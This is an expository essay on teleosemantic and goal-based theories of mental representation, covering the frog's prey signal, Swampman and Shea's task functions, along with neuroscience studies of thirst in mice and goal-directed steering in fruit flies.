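Light on the retina also causes the state, so Neander needs a second condition to exclude it. Selection favored responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, whereas responding to the object was not a means of responding to the light. The content is therefore the object's visible features. (Critics disagree about whether this condition fits with the rest of her theory.)

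Neander's theory has the advantage of fitting how scientists explain vision. They generally suppose that a visual system first represents an object's surface features and only later, if at all, what makes the object useful. Millikan's theory, by contrast, can imply that the frog represents only the useful property. Neander's theory also avoids the problem of the infected fly, since no frog's eye responds to the absence of infection. It also implies that the kimu represent red.

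An obvious objection to Neander's theory is that it implies a frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Neander can reply that mistakes are still possible. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, another part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and the signal is then wrong because a hand is not small. It seems acceptable to say that a frog snapping at a pellet sees correctly but gets nothing to eat. The theory does not extend easily to human thought because, as Millikan points out, tomorrow has never caused anyone to think about tomorrow. Neander meant it only for perception, so she would need something else to explain such thoughts.

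Another answer, from Nicholas Agar, combines both properties into *small, dark, moving food*. Manolo Martínez instead chooses the kind of thing that explains why those properties usually occur together, which gives something like *fly*. The table shows which snaps would involve a mistake for each possible content of the frog's state.

| Content of the frog's state | Dark pellet | Edible dark beetle | Edible pale moth |
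|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan, Papineau) | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Small, dark, moving food (Agar) | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| Fly (Martínez) | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Watching frogs can't settle this, because all four theories predict the same snaps. Schulte (2012), in *How Frogs See the World*, suggests asking which content fits the best scientific explanations of the animal's behavior, instead of relying on intuition. By that test, Neander's answer does better than Millikan's, at least for explaining how the frog picks out its targets. Biologists still need to mention food to explain why frogs have the mechanism and why some snaps waste effort, but they can do so without claiming that the frog represents food.

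Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that no existing account solves the problem, and proposes a version of teleosemantics based on explanation. Bergman (2021) thinks the frog's state may simply have no single exact content, much as no exact number of hairs makes someone bald. Such indeterminacy would be implausible for human beliefs, but Bergman argues that it need not extend to them. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, also accepts some indeterminacy about what selection favored, but thinks it is narrowly limited. Both seem right about the frog. Its state is about the thing in front of it and not about the weather, and its behavior may not require more precision than that.

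### States that describe and command at once

The frog's signal leads directly to a snap, whereas a human belief that there is an insect on the table does not make anyone do anything in particular. Millikan suggests that a state like the frog's has two contents, one descriptive (*food there*) and one directive (*snap there*). She calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Similarly, a beaver that slaps the water with its tail tells other beavers that there is danger and that they should dive.

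This description is attractive for simple animals because it doesn't require them to have separate states for the facts and for what they want, plus a process for combining them. It also fits Millikan's theory, since the consumer gives the state both a condition for success and a job.

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if we add this claim to the central principles of teleosemantics, every representation must be a pushmi-pullyu, which undermines one of the main reasons for introducing the idea. If every representation needs a consumer, and every consumer has something to do, then even a belief about the table seems to carry an instruction, and the contrast between frogs and people disappears.

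Millikan could try to keep the contrast by saying that a state is directive only if its consumer has the function of producing one specific result in response. The frog's signal has such a result, whereas a belief about an insect can lead to different results depending on whether the person is hungry, is frightened or studies insects. This reply would need a principled way to decide how specific a result has to be, which the simplest versions of teleosemantics lack.

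### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a freak accident that produces an exact physical copy of him in a swamp. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends cannot tell them apart. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of his parts has a selected function. On the standard theories, he therefore has no beliefs and perceives nothing. Many people find this very hard to accept.

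Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts with an example about his old car, a Tercel. Suppose a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of the car, except that the needle on its "gas gauge" does not move with the amount of gas in the "tank". The gauge is not broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything, but we would be tempted to say that it is. Perhaps we make the same mistake when we attribute thoughts to Swampman.

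The comparison works better for functions than for minds. If consciousness depends only on what is going on in the brain at the time, Swampman can have an experience of red. It will then seem to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on the brain. Neander and Papineau instead allow that Swampman could be conscious without having thoughts about anything, which is almost as surprising.

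Millikan and Neander also argue that intuitions about Swampman are poor evidence. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but they were wrong to think it possible, because they didn't know what water was. If content turns out to depend on history, we may be wrong about Swampman in the same way. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. His critics object that a theory of what content consists of should cover possible cases too.

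Some people say that Swampman does have thoughts, because it is useful to explain him *as if* something had optimized his thoughts to match the world. The forum discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman* contains both this suggestion and the natural objection that it abandons the idea that history determines content. Others look for functions that do not depend on evolutionary history.

Swampman is a real problem for the standard theories, but not a fatal one, because biologists classify many things by history. If we classified kidneys only by what they can do now, we would have to include Swampman's and exclude those of people on dialysis. A more practical worry is whether a history of selection can explain anything about how an animal works today. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, examines the charge that teleosemantics confuses explanations of how a trait evolved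 with explanations of how it works now, and calls for an analysis of both the system's present properties and its history. Like Ludwig's complaint about Dretske, this worry applies to real frogs as well as imaginary people.

### Can accuracy come from fitness?

Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that accuracy and fitness are different kinds of success. Natural selection favors states that help an animal survive and reproduce, whether or not those states are accurate. An animal that often flees when there is no danger may outlive one that waits until it is sure of a threat.

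Burge is right that a signal can be useful without being reliably accurate. Suppose that a beaver uses 1 unit of energy to dive, and loses the equivalent of 100 units if it fails to dive when there is a predator. Diving is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If only 5 in 100 alarm splashes are made when a predator is present, diving every time uses 100 units and saves 500, so selection will favor the system even though 95% of its alarms are false.

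This doesn't refute Millikan, because her theory does not equate being accurate with being useful on average. The system survived because of the 5 dives that saved a beaver, and those dives succeeded because there was danger. The splash therefore means *danger*, and the other 95 alarms are false. It does not mean *at least a 1% chance of danger*, which would make all 100 alarms correct, because that chance was the same every time and so does not explain why those 5 dives were the ones that saved a life.

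An alarm that people have built may even represent something without ever having been right. A radiation detector in a building that has never had a leak might have gone off only because of faults. It still has the function of warning of radiation because its makers designed it to do so, much as the octopus's new pattern gets its function from the mechanism that made it. But if an alarm system evolved by natural selection, some ancestral alarms must have been right, because otherwise the system would have brought no benefit and selection would not have preserved it.

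Burge also objected that these theories imply that representations exist almost everywhere, including in plants and bacteria, where talk of representation explains nothing. Artiga accepts that the theories apply this widely and argues that applying them this way is useful. Schulte instead proposes to narrow the theory with a condition borrowed from Burge, that the producer must have a constancy mechanism, such as one that keeps track of an object's real size as its distance changes. If a frog's signal depended only on visual angle, the frog could not tell a nearby fly from a distant bird, and under this condition it would not represent size at all.

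### Responding without being true or false

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that basic minds have no content, object more generally. They argue that selection can explain why a frog responds to flies, and even why flies are the proper target of its response, but that a response can be directed at the right or wrong target without being true or false.

Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, separate two requirements in this objection. Content must be capable of being true or false, and it must be *intensional*, meaning that two contents can differ even when they pick out the same things. For example, someone can believe that an animal has a heart without believing that it has a kidney, even if every animal with one has the other. They point out that the objection succeeds only if teleosemantics has to meet both.

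There is a good case that it meets the requirement about truth. A heart fails because of a fault in the heart or the body, but when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, nothing in the frog need be at fault, at least on Millikan's theory. The snap fails because the frog's state does not match what is there. The honeybee's waggle dance is a clearer example, because its direction and length vary with the direction and distance of nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. Each possible dance has its own condition for success, so a particular dance can be wrong about the distance and right about the direction, which seems enough for a very simple kind of truth.

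Intensionality is harder to explain, but a theory of the frog may not need it, because a frog has no use for two ways of thinking about the same fly. People do have a use for thinking about the same thing in different ways, so Hutto and Myin have a stronger argument if they mean that selection alone does not explain human beliefs.

### Does the theory assume what it has to explain?

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu thinks large language models make this question more urgent, because they perform well without clearly having gone through a transition from lacking representations to having them, but the argument applies to theories of mind in general. Wu distinguishes a theory that leaves something unexplained, as every theory does, from one that assumes what it is supposed to explain, as an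 account of the first replicator would if it appealed to genetic replication.

Wu agrees that natural selection does not presuppose representation, but argues that the consumer's role does. Selection can give a state content only if the state already guides behavior in the right way, and Wu describes this as the consumer already using the state as a guiding representation. If so, teleosemantics explains which content a state has but not how states came to have content at all.

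The argument goes wrong, at least for simple cases, in the step from guiding behavior to being used *as a representation*. Suppose a mutation connects a light-sensitive cell to a muscle, so that the animal jerks away when a shadow falls on it. At this stage there is just a cause and an effect. The animals that jerk away are caught less often, and after some generations, animals have the connection because it helped their ancestors escape when the shadow was a predator's. Now the cell and the muscle have functions, and the cell's activity has a condition for success. We can describe each step without assuming that anything had content at the beginning. Like most things that evolve, representation may have no exact starting point.

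Wu has a richer kind of representation in mind, though. Its content must affect how the system uses it, and its errors must count as failures within the system's own organization, not just to an observer. The animal in this story never finds out that a shadow was only a cloud, because selection favored the connection in its ancestors without giving any individual a way to notice a mistake. Teleosemantics has not yet explained how animals came to notice their mistakes, which makes the theory incomplete but not circular.

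## What a goal is and how it decides which correlations count

Teleosemantics explains what a frog's signal is about by what similar signals did for the frog's ancestors. But animals learn to pursue things that their ancestors never met, and people build machines that have no ancestors. A more general idea is that content depends on what a system is trying to bring about, wherever that aim came from. The argument is short:

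1. An internal state correlates with many environmental variables.
2. Only some of these correlations make a difference to whether the system succeeds.
3. What counts as success depends on the system's goal.
4. So the goal determines which correlations are informative for the system.

For example, the cell of the animal that hunts in shallow water correlates with prey, shadows and the time of day. If the goal is to eat, the time of day matters only as a clue to prey. Now imagine another animal that has an identical cell but overheats easily and uses the cell to find shade. For this animal, the shadow of a leaf is as good as the shadow of a fish. The two cells have the same correlations, but different ones matter because the animals have different goals.

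The goal of eating doesn't by itself determine whether an internal state represents the prey or a nearer cause such as the shadow, so the argument proves less than it may seem to. We also need to explain what a goal is without appealing to desires or intentions, because these already have content.

A *goal state* is, roughly, an outcome that a system tends to reach or keep despite disturbance. There are at least four ways to make this definition more exact.

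### A set value corrected by feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behavior in terms of feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns on the heater if the room is too cold. The goal state is a room at, say, 20°C. The setting inside the thermostat is an *internal goal signal*.

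Wiener applied the same idea to the body. As Adams recounts in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, Wiener pointed out that when people pick up a cigarette, a measure of how much of the task remains regulates the movement, and they don't choose which muscles to move. He supported this with cases where the feedback fails. In tabes dorsalis, syphilis interrupts the signals that travel from the joints and tendons through the spinal cord, and patients lose their sense of where their limbs are.

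This account makes goals less mysterious because the present difference between the hand and the cigarette guides the movement, so the future outcome does not have to cause anything. On this account, the correlations that matter are those that carry information about that difference.

However, Shea notes that feedback accounts do not easily cover an animal searching for food that isn't there, since there is no target to measure a distance from. They also don't explain why the set value counts as the goal. If someone knocks the dial to 35°C, the thermostat will keep the room at 35°C just as efficiently, and feedback alone doesn't determine whether this is a failure or a new goal.

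### MacKay on messages and readiness

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, used goals to explain what messages mean. Adams quotes his complaint that communication engineers "have not developed a concept of information at all", only a theory of how unexpected a message is. In *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (1969), MacKay proposed that the meaning of a message is its selective effect on the receiver's states of readiness for goal-directed action.

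MacKay wrote of readiness rather than action because a message can mean something to people who do nothing about it. If you hear that a bridge is closed, you may stay in your chair, but you are ready to take the other road if you go into town. The effect is selective because the message picks out one state of readiness from all those you could have been in.

Suppose two farmers hear a forecast of rain. Rain was as likely as not, and such forecasts are right 90% of the time, so each farmer gets about 0.53 bits of information about the weather. The first wants to make hay and had been ready to mow as soon as the tractor was free, but is now ready to leave the grass standing. The second wants to keep seedlings alive and had been ready to water them at noon, but is now ready to leave them to the rain. Both farmers get the same message and the same amount of information, but the message selects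 a different state of readiness in each because their goals differ. A neighbor who works underground all day also gets about 0.53 bits, but the forecast may mean nothing to the neighbor in MacKay's sense.

In Shea's example, a firefly's flash means something like *receptive female here* to other fireflies, but predators use it to find a small nutritious insect.

MacKay's definition explains why a message matters to one receiver and not to another, but it doesn't explain error. A false forecast of rain has the same effect on the farmer's readiness as a true one. To explain what makes it false, we could add that leaving the grass standing suits wet weather and not dry. But then the content comes from the conditions under which the farmer succeeds as well as from the forecast's effect.

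### Shea's task functions

In Shea's theory, an outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system produces the outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different external conditions that could have affected whether it succeeded. Second, natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival has stabilized the outcome, or someone designed the system to produce it.

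Reaching for an object meets both conditions. If an experimenter secretly moves the target while a person's eyes are jumping from one point to another, the person's hand still changes course and reaches it. If the person puts on goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to the left, they miss at first but learn over a series of trials to hit the target again. A person can have the first ability without the second, since people with damage to the cerebellum can correct a reach that is under way but do not adapt to the goggles.

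Something can reliably end up in one place without having a task function. A ball that constantly shakes itself would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it would shake the same way whatever was around it.

Shea's main example is a simple robot that moves along a workbench to a power source. One internal register, r, correlates with the robot's position, and another, t, correlates with the location of the power source. The robot subtracts one from the other and sets its speed by the difference. If the power source is at 80 cm and the robot covers half the remaining distance every second, it will go from 0 to 40 cm, then 60, then 70. If we push it back to 20 cm, it will move toward the power source again.

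Reaching the power source becomes a task function once recharging there has helped to keep the robot running. Shea also describes a version that learns, in which t changes at random until the robot happens to recharge, and then stays fixed. If noise later changes t and the robot reliably goes to the wrong place, its history makes this a failure rather than a new goal. The same answer works for the thermostat if the intentions of whoever set the dial take the place of the robot's history.

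If there is a lamp at one end of the bench, r also correlates with the brightness of the light. Shea's rule is that a state represents whatever figures most directly in a causal explanation of how the system achieves its task functions. Brightness helps explain the robot's arrival only because it correlates with position, so r represents position.

Shea also offers a rough test, which is to imagine strengthening each of a state's correlations in turn and ask which change would most help the system succeed. We can try this on the hunting animal, assuming as before that a catch gives it 5 units of food and a lunge uses 1. Out of 200 occasions, 100 have prey and 10 have a leaf but no prey.

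| What the cell matches perfectly | Lunges | Catches | Net food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (as things are) | 100 | 82 | 310 |
| Shadow | 100 | 90 | 350 |
| Prey or leaf | 110 | 100 | 390 |
| Prey | 100 | 100 | 400 |

The test chooses *prey* over both the nearer cause and the disjunction *prey or leaf*, which none of the purely probabilistic theories that Roche and Sober tested could do. It can do this because it also considers the value of the outcome. Wasted lunges must lower that value, because if we counted only catches, *prey* and *prey or leaf* would tie.

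Real prey sometimes escape, though, so a cell that matched *prey that will not escape* would do even better. Shea deals with such cases by restricting the test to natural properties, because he argues that artificial combinations make poor causal explanations. This is reasonable, but it means that the goal alone doesn't decide which correlations count. Shea also accepts that some indeterminacy remains. The robot's t might represent the location of a power source or of somewhere worth reaching, and nothing in the robot's history distinguishes the two.

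Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao develop a related idea for models of communication. They define a signal's *functional content* by how much different states of the world help stabilize the way senders and receivers use it. Unlike correlational information, functional content excludes states that correlate with the signal but don't help explain why it is used.

### Keeping oneself going

Some philosophers look for goals in what an organism needs now rather than in its history. According to Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard (2002), functions serve a system's ability to create the conditions it needs to persist. This applies to systems that would fall apart if they stopped working. A mouse is such a system because it has to keep breathing, eating and repairing itself, whereas a rock can last for years without doing anything. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends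 on this pumping and in turn keeps the heart going. The relevant correlations are then the ones that affect viability, a measure of how well a system continues to exist.

Barandiaran and Rama apply this approach to behavior in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. On their view, an animal's habits form a network that maintains itself much as a body does, since using a habit strengthens it and habits depend on one another. More specific goals help maintain the whole network and have smaller goals under them. For example, someone who wants a glass of ginger ale needs to find ginger ale and a glass, and can try a shop if the fridge is empty.

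Barandiaran and Rama think of goals as attractors, which are states a system tends to move towards, but they deny that every attractor is a goal. Otherwise, an animal's goal would be wherever it ended up, so it could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die.

They therefore set three further requirements. First, the behavior has to start in relation to the goal. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on the street bends down in order to pick it up, but was not walking there in order to find it. Second, the animal must be able to adjust to disturbances or switch to other means. Third, the outcome has to affect what the animal does next. After succeeding, it moves on to something else, and after failing, it tries again, changes its approach or gives up.

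The third requirement helps explain how an animal's own mistakes can matter to it. A history of selection doesn't explain this. Barandiaran and Rama illustrate the requirement with an error that infants make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B as the infant watches, but after a delay of a few seconds the infant searches at A. Infants look more at the people around them just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find the toy there. After more trials, they start to search at B.

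Barandiaran and Rama say the mistake is a lack of coordination between the infant's habits and its goal, such as when the infant looks towards B but moves towards A. This explains error without mentioning evolution. But they also say that a habit has the goal of repeating itself, and by that standard the search at A succeeds. The search counts as a mistake only if getting the toy takes priority. It surely does for the infant, but their account would be stronger if it explained how to rank conflicting goals.

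Shea agrees that contributing to survival can create functions, but counts only contributions that have already happened. Almost anything an animal does could help it survive in some circumstances, so counting possible contributions would give it far too many functions. Shea also discusses an objection from the philosopher Paul Griffiths. Males of several small Australian marsupial species put so much effort into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying. Their mating behavior clearly has a function, but it isn't keeping the male alive. Shea can explain this function by saying that natural selection stabilized the behavior, but it is harder to see how someone who relies only on self-maintenance would explain it.

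### Staying unsurprised

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle also starts from the fact that living things stay within a limited range of states. The surprise of a sensory state s is −log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability of s given the system's past. If 99% of the time a fish senses water between 18 and 22°C, sensing that range has a surprise of about 0.01 bits. A temperature it senses one time in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits. Free energy, a statistical quantity rather than energy in the ordinary sense, is an upper limit on surprise. According to the principle, systems that keep themselves going will appear to minimize free energy. The fish can lower it by swimming back to water at its usual temperature.

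The principle applies to systems with a boundary called a *Markov blanket*. The outside affects the inside only through the system's sensory states, and the inside affects the outside only through its active states. A bacterium's membrane is roughly such a boundary. A drop of ink in water has no lasting boundary because it soon spreads out.

Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, argue that any system that meets Friston's conditions also has a selected function. Such a system keeps returning to states it has been in before. Mann and Pain treat each later stage as a copy of the earlier stages in the same state. The earlier stages' effects on their surroundings help explain why the system still exists, so these effects satisfy Millikan's definition of a function.

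Treating a bacterium as its own descendant is odd, and Mann and Pain admit that it stretches Millikan's definition "almost to breaking point". As a fallback, they argue that if systems can get functions merely by persisting, then Friston's systems have them. Their arguments are only about models, and they leave open which real systems fit the models.

Even if the argument works, the two theories differ on what a system is ultimately trying to do. For Friston, the ultimate goal is to keep free energy low and reproduction is a means to it, whereas for Millikan, reproduction is the goal and keeping free energy low is the means. The marsupials seem to support Millikan's view, since a male that risks death to reproduce is unlikely to be doing so to stay within his usual states.

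Low surprise also has two weaknesses as an account of goals. First, it is the same goal for every system, so it can't distinguish the correlations that matter to a fish from those that matter to a bacterium until we specify what is usual for each. Second, what is usual may not be good, as when an animal has been ill for years and its symptoms no longer surprise it.

| Idea of a goal | What counts as failure | An awkward case |
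|---|---|---|
| Set value (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow) | A remaining difference from the setting | Someone knocks the dial |
| Task function (Shea) | Not producing an outcome that history or design made the system's task | An exact copy of an animal that has only just come into existence |
| Self-maintenance (Bickhard; Barandiaran and Rama) | Upsetting processes on which the rest of the system depends | A male that risks death to mate |
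| Low surprise (Friston) | Unusual sensory states | An animal that is used to being ill |

Shea's account seems the best of the four for deciding what a state represents, mainly because it allows for several sources of goals. Swampman is also less of a problem for it than he seems because, unlike the standard theories, it gives him functions as soon as he has learned something or done something that helped keep him alive. Mann and Pain reach a similar result, since on their account Swampman needs some history before anything can count as surprising for him.

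### Is the argument circular?

If a system's goals are things it represents, then using goals to explain content is circular, because representing a goal already requires content. Shea answers that a system can have a task function without representing it. Natural selection can stabilize an outcome that nothing in the animal represents, and food can reinforce a rat's behavior whether or not the rat represents food as a reward.

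The robot shows how a represented goal can come after a task function. Its internal goal signal, t, represents the location of the power source because t correlates with that location and the correlation helps explain how the robot gets there. Reaching the power source became a task function because of the effects of recharging, not because t already represented anything.

Designed systems are an exception, because a thermostat's goal, for example, comes from what somebody intended. Shea accepts this and excludes them from his explanation of where content originally comes from.

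This seems a good answer for reaching, hunting and navigating. It doesn't cover goals that someone has only because they thought of them, such as writing an opera. The thought of the opera must already have its content before it can set a standard of success. Shea doesn't claim that the theory covers such goals, since it is about processes simpler than beliefs and desires.

### Does content change with the goal?

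Shea discusses an experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues (2013) that suggests a state need not change its content every time the animal wants something else, even if the goal determines content. Monkeys watched a cloud of red and green dots, some moving left and some right. A symbol on the screen showed whether the monkey would get juice for moving its eyes to report the main color or the main direction.

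The same network of cells in the prefrontal cortex carried information about both direction and color. When the task was to report the direction, the color information was still there but had little or no effect on the choice, and the reverse was true when the task was to report the color.

Shea describes the network as representing both color and motion all the time, with a separate signal about the task determining which one drives the choice. This is better than saying that the network represents color only during the color task, because it explains how the monkey can switch tasks from one trial to the next without relearning what the cells' activity stands for.

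The case is fairly easy for Shea, however, because the monkey wanted juice throughout and only the way to get it changed. In other cases a change of goal should change the content. If the robot's power source moves and a new recharge resets t, then t represents a new location. The firefly's flash has different contents for mates and for predators because their responses to it evolved for different purposes. So content depends on the goals that shaped how a state is used over time, and the current goal usually affects only what the system does with that state.

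MacKay's definition gives a different result because it ties meaning to what a receiver is ready to do. If the first farmer gives up on hay, the forecast's meaning changes for that farmer, even though it still predicts rain. It would be clearer to say that MacKay defined a message's significance to someone, which changes with their goals and is separate from the message's content.

### Who decides what the goal is?

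We can't tell whether something has a goal just by whether it looks purposeful. People watching a squirrel raid a bird feeder can't help seeing that it wants the nuts, but they also see goals in the movements of geometric shapes on a screen.

Barandiaran and Rama say that an organism's goals come from its own organization, whereas designers or users assign goals to artifacts. If a robot stops after finishing its task, success may matter only to the people watching. By this standard, finding the power source isn't enough to give Shea's robot a goal of its own. Shea is more willing to credit machines with goals, but agrees that observers don't decide what those goals are. What stabilized an outcome and which correlations explain it are matters of fact. If causal explanations turned out to depend on our interests, content would too, but so would the findings of every other science.

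There may not always be a single goal to find. A rat can learn to press a lever that electrically stimulates the reward centers of its own brain. This gives the rat a new task function, even though the stimulation doesn't help it survive or reproduce. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it learned to reach. Shea says that only getting the grape does so directly. That is plausible, but it depends heavily on what "directly" means, and it is not always obvious which effect in a chain should count as the goal. Sometimes an experimenter can find out by separating the effects, for example by rewarding the arm movement when there is no grape, and seeing which of them keeps the behavior going.

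## How thirst and a chosen heading change what a signal does

A current goal can change what an internal state correlates with, or it can change only what the state causes. The monkeys in Mante's experiment seemed to show only a change in what the state causes, but their goal of getting juice stayed the same throughout. Mice that drink until they have had enough, and flies that choose a direction and keep to it, better show what a change in goal does.

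### The same smell before and after drinking

Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, kept mice short of water and trained them with two odors. Licking a spout produced water after one odor, which came on two thirds of the trials, but not after the other. The mice licked after the water odor nearly every time, for 226 trials on average, until they had drunk enough and stopped. The researchers then presented the same odors for about 78 more trials.

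Recordings from 21 mice over 87 sessions covered 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions, about 255 neurons at a time. In a thirsty mouse, the water odor set off activity that began in the olfactory regions within about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region within about 300. The first lick came after about 860 milliseconds, so licking can't have caused the spread. In a sated mouse, the same odor produced a weaker, briefer response in many regions, and the mouse did not lick.

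To find out how much information about the odors remained, Allen and colleagues trained a decoder, a statistical procedure that predicts the odor from the neurons' firing in the first half second. In thirsty mice, it could identify the odor from neurons throughout the brain. In sated mice, its accuracy fell to near chance in much of the brain but stayed high in the olfactory regions. The change was significant in 18 of the 29 regions tested.

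They had trained this decoder only on trials with thirsty mice, so it might have failed because a sated brain encodes odors differently, rather than because the information was lost. In later sessions they trained it on both thirsty and sated trials, and decoding from many regions was still worse when the mice were sated. A real loss of information seems more likely, although a different kind of decoder might recover some of it.

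Thirst also affected firing before any odor arrived. About 35% of the neurons changed their background firing as the mice became sated. Of these, 4,584 slowed down and 3,811 sped up.

### Switching thirst back on

A mouse becomes sated late in a session, when it may also be tired. To rule out tiredness as the explanation, Allen and colleagues used light to activate thirst-sensing neurons in seven mice that had already drunk enough. The mice began licking again, after 94% of the water odors, compared with 97% when they were naturally thirsty. The widespread response to the odor also returned. Among the neurons whose background firing had fallen with satiety, 67% fired faster, and among those whose firing had risen, 71% fired more slowly. When the light went off, the mice stopped licking and the odor responses returned to the sated pattern.

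The reversal was incomplete. A decoder using activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex still classified the stimulated mice as sated. Allen and colleagues suggest that these regions may have access to memories of recent drinking.

The stimulated mouse is much like the thermostat whose dial someone has knocked. Its body has enough water, but it has the internal goal signal that normally accompanies a shortage. If we go by what natural selection kept the thirst neurons for, their activity is mistaken. The mouse's response to the odor is not mistaken, because licking does produce water.

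Allen and colleagues left open whether they had found a state specific to thirst or a more general form of arousal. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023) followed up by studying mice that were both hungry and thirsty and had to choose between food and water. The activity of some groups of neurons differed persistently depending on which the mice chose. This is some evidence that arousal isn't the full explanation, because greater alertness alone would not determine whether a mouse chooses food or water.

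### A compass that also works in the dark

The mouse recordings cover so many cells that it is hard to tell which ones carry the goal and which ones use it. These are easier to tell apart in fruit flies. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, recorded from neurons that form a ring in the middle of the fly's brain. Each fly walked on a ball with its head held still, and its steps controlled the scene on a screen around it. The review *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how these neurons divide the ring into 16 wedges, with about five or six neighboring wedges especially active at any moment. This "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns.

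When there are landmarks, the bump follows them. In darkness it follows the fly's own movements, and when the fly has neither kind of cue, the bump stays where it was.

*Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025) reports that the place on the ring that corresponds to a given heading differs from fly to fly, because each fly learns its own match between the ring and what it sees. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) therefore uses "compass" in a limited sense. Each neuron must correspond to the same outside direction over the times and distances that matter for the behavior, but that direction may be different on another occasion.

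To steer, a fly needs to know both which way it is facing and which way it is trying to go. A fly facing east should turn left to go north and right to go south, but the bump of neural activity that tracks its heading is in the same place either way.

### A signal for where the fly is going

Flies will often walk in one direction for meters, even when nothing obvious attracts them. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* describes how Jonathan Green and colleagues set out in 2019 to show that the flies had an internal goal direction and weren't walking straight by chance. If an experimenter suddenly rotates the scene around a fly walking this way, it usually turns back to its earlier heading.

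Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found a second bump of activity, in cells called FC2, that seems to mark the fly's goal. Correlation alone could not show this, because a fly that keeps to its chosen direction faces its goal most of the time, which makes a goal signal correlate with heading too. The compass bump's correlation with a landmark's position was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, and the FC2 bump's was 0.61.

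To separate the fly's heading from its goal, the researchers rotated the scene by 90° and held it there for two seconds. The compass bump moved by about 90°, while the FC2 bump on average stayed put. They analyzed only trials on which the fly later returned to its old heading, because otherwise its goal might have changed. The restriction is sensible, but it means they inferred the goal from the fly's behavior before looking for it in the brain.

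They then used light to activate FC2 cells at two places about half the structure's width apart, to test the cells' causal role. If position in the structure marks the goal direction, the flies should have walked in two nearly opposite directions. The directions they took differed by 166° on average. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation. But it does not show that FC2 stores the goal, because the bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term goal seemed not to change. The goal may be stored elsewhere and only pass through these cells.

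### One heading, two turns

The compass and the goal signal meet in a set of steering cells called PFL3, some of which drive left turns and some right turns. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) model how these cells compare heading with goal, representing each as an arrow. Both groups of cells receive the same goal arrow, but each receives a copy of the heading arrow rotated 67.5° in the direction that group turns the fly. Each group adds its two arrows, and the fly turns in the direction driven by the group with the longer sum.

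If two arrows have length 1 and the angle between them is δ, their sum has length 2 cos(δ/2). If a fly is facing east (90° on a compass), the left-turning group's copy points to 22.5° and the right-turning group's to 157.5°. A goal to the northeast, at 45°, is 22.5° from the left group's arrow and 112.5° from the right group's. The sums are 2 cos(11.25°) = 1.96 for the left group and 2 cos(56.25°) = 1.11 for the right, so the fly turns left. If the goal is south, at 180°, the sums are 0.39 and 1.96, and the fly turns right.

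| Goal of a fly facing east | Left-turning group | Right-turning group | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 1.96 | 1.11 | Left |
| East | 1.66 | 1.66 | None |
| South | 0.39 | 1.96 | Right |
| West | 1.11 | 1.11 | None |

In the last row, a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no signal to turn, yet real flies turn quickly in this position. Westeinde and colleagues found that another group of cells, PFL2, is most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Activating these cells made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction, and slowed their forward walking. That would move the fly off the point of balance, and the left and right groups could then steer it toward its goal. PFL2 may not be the only solution, though. A model in *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits* (2026) produces similar steering with the left and right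 groups alone, by making each most active when the fly is 135° from its goal.

The arrows simplify what happens in individual cells. Westeinde and colleagues found that the goal changed how strongly a steering cell's firing rate varied with heading, but saw no such change in its membrane voltage. In their model, the goal adds a constant amount to the cell's input. Suppose that heading moves the input between −1 and 1, and that the cell fires in proportion to any amount above zero. If the goal adds 1, the total runs from 0 to 2 and the firing varies with heading over the whole range. If the goal subtracts 1, the total runs from −2 to 0 and the cell never fires. The input varies with heading by the same amount in both cases, but this variation affects the cells downstream only in the first.

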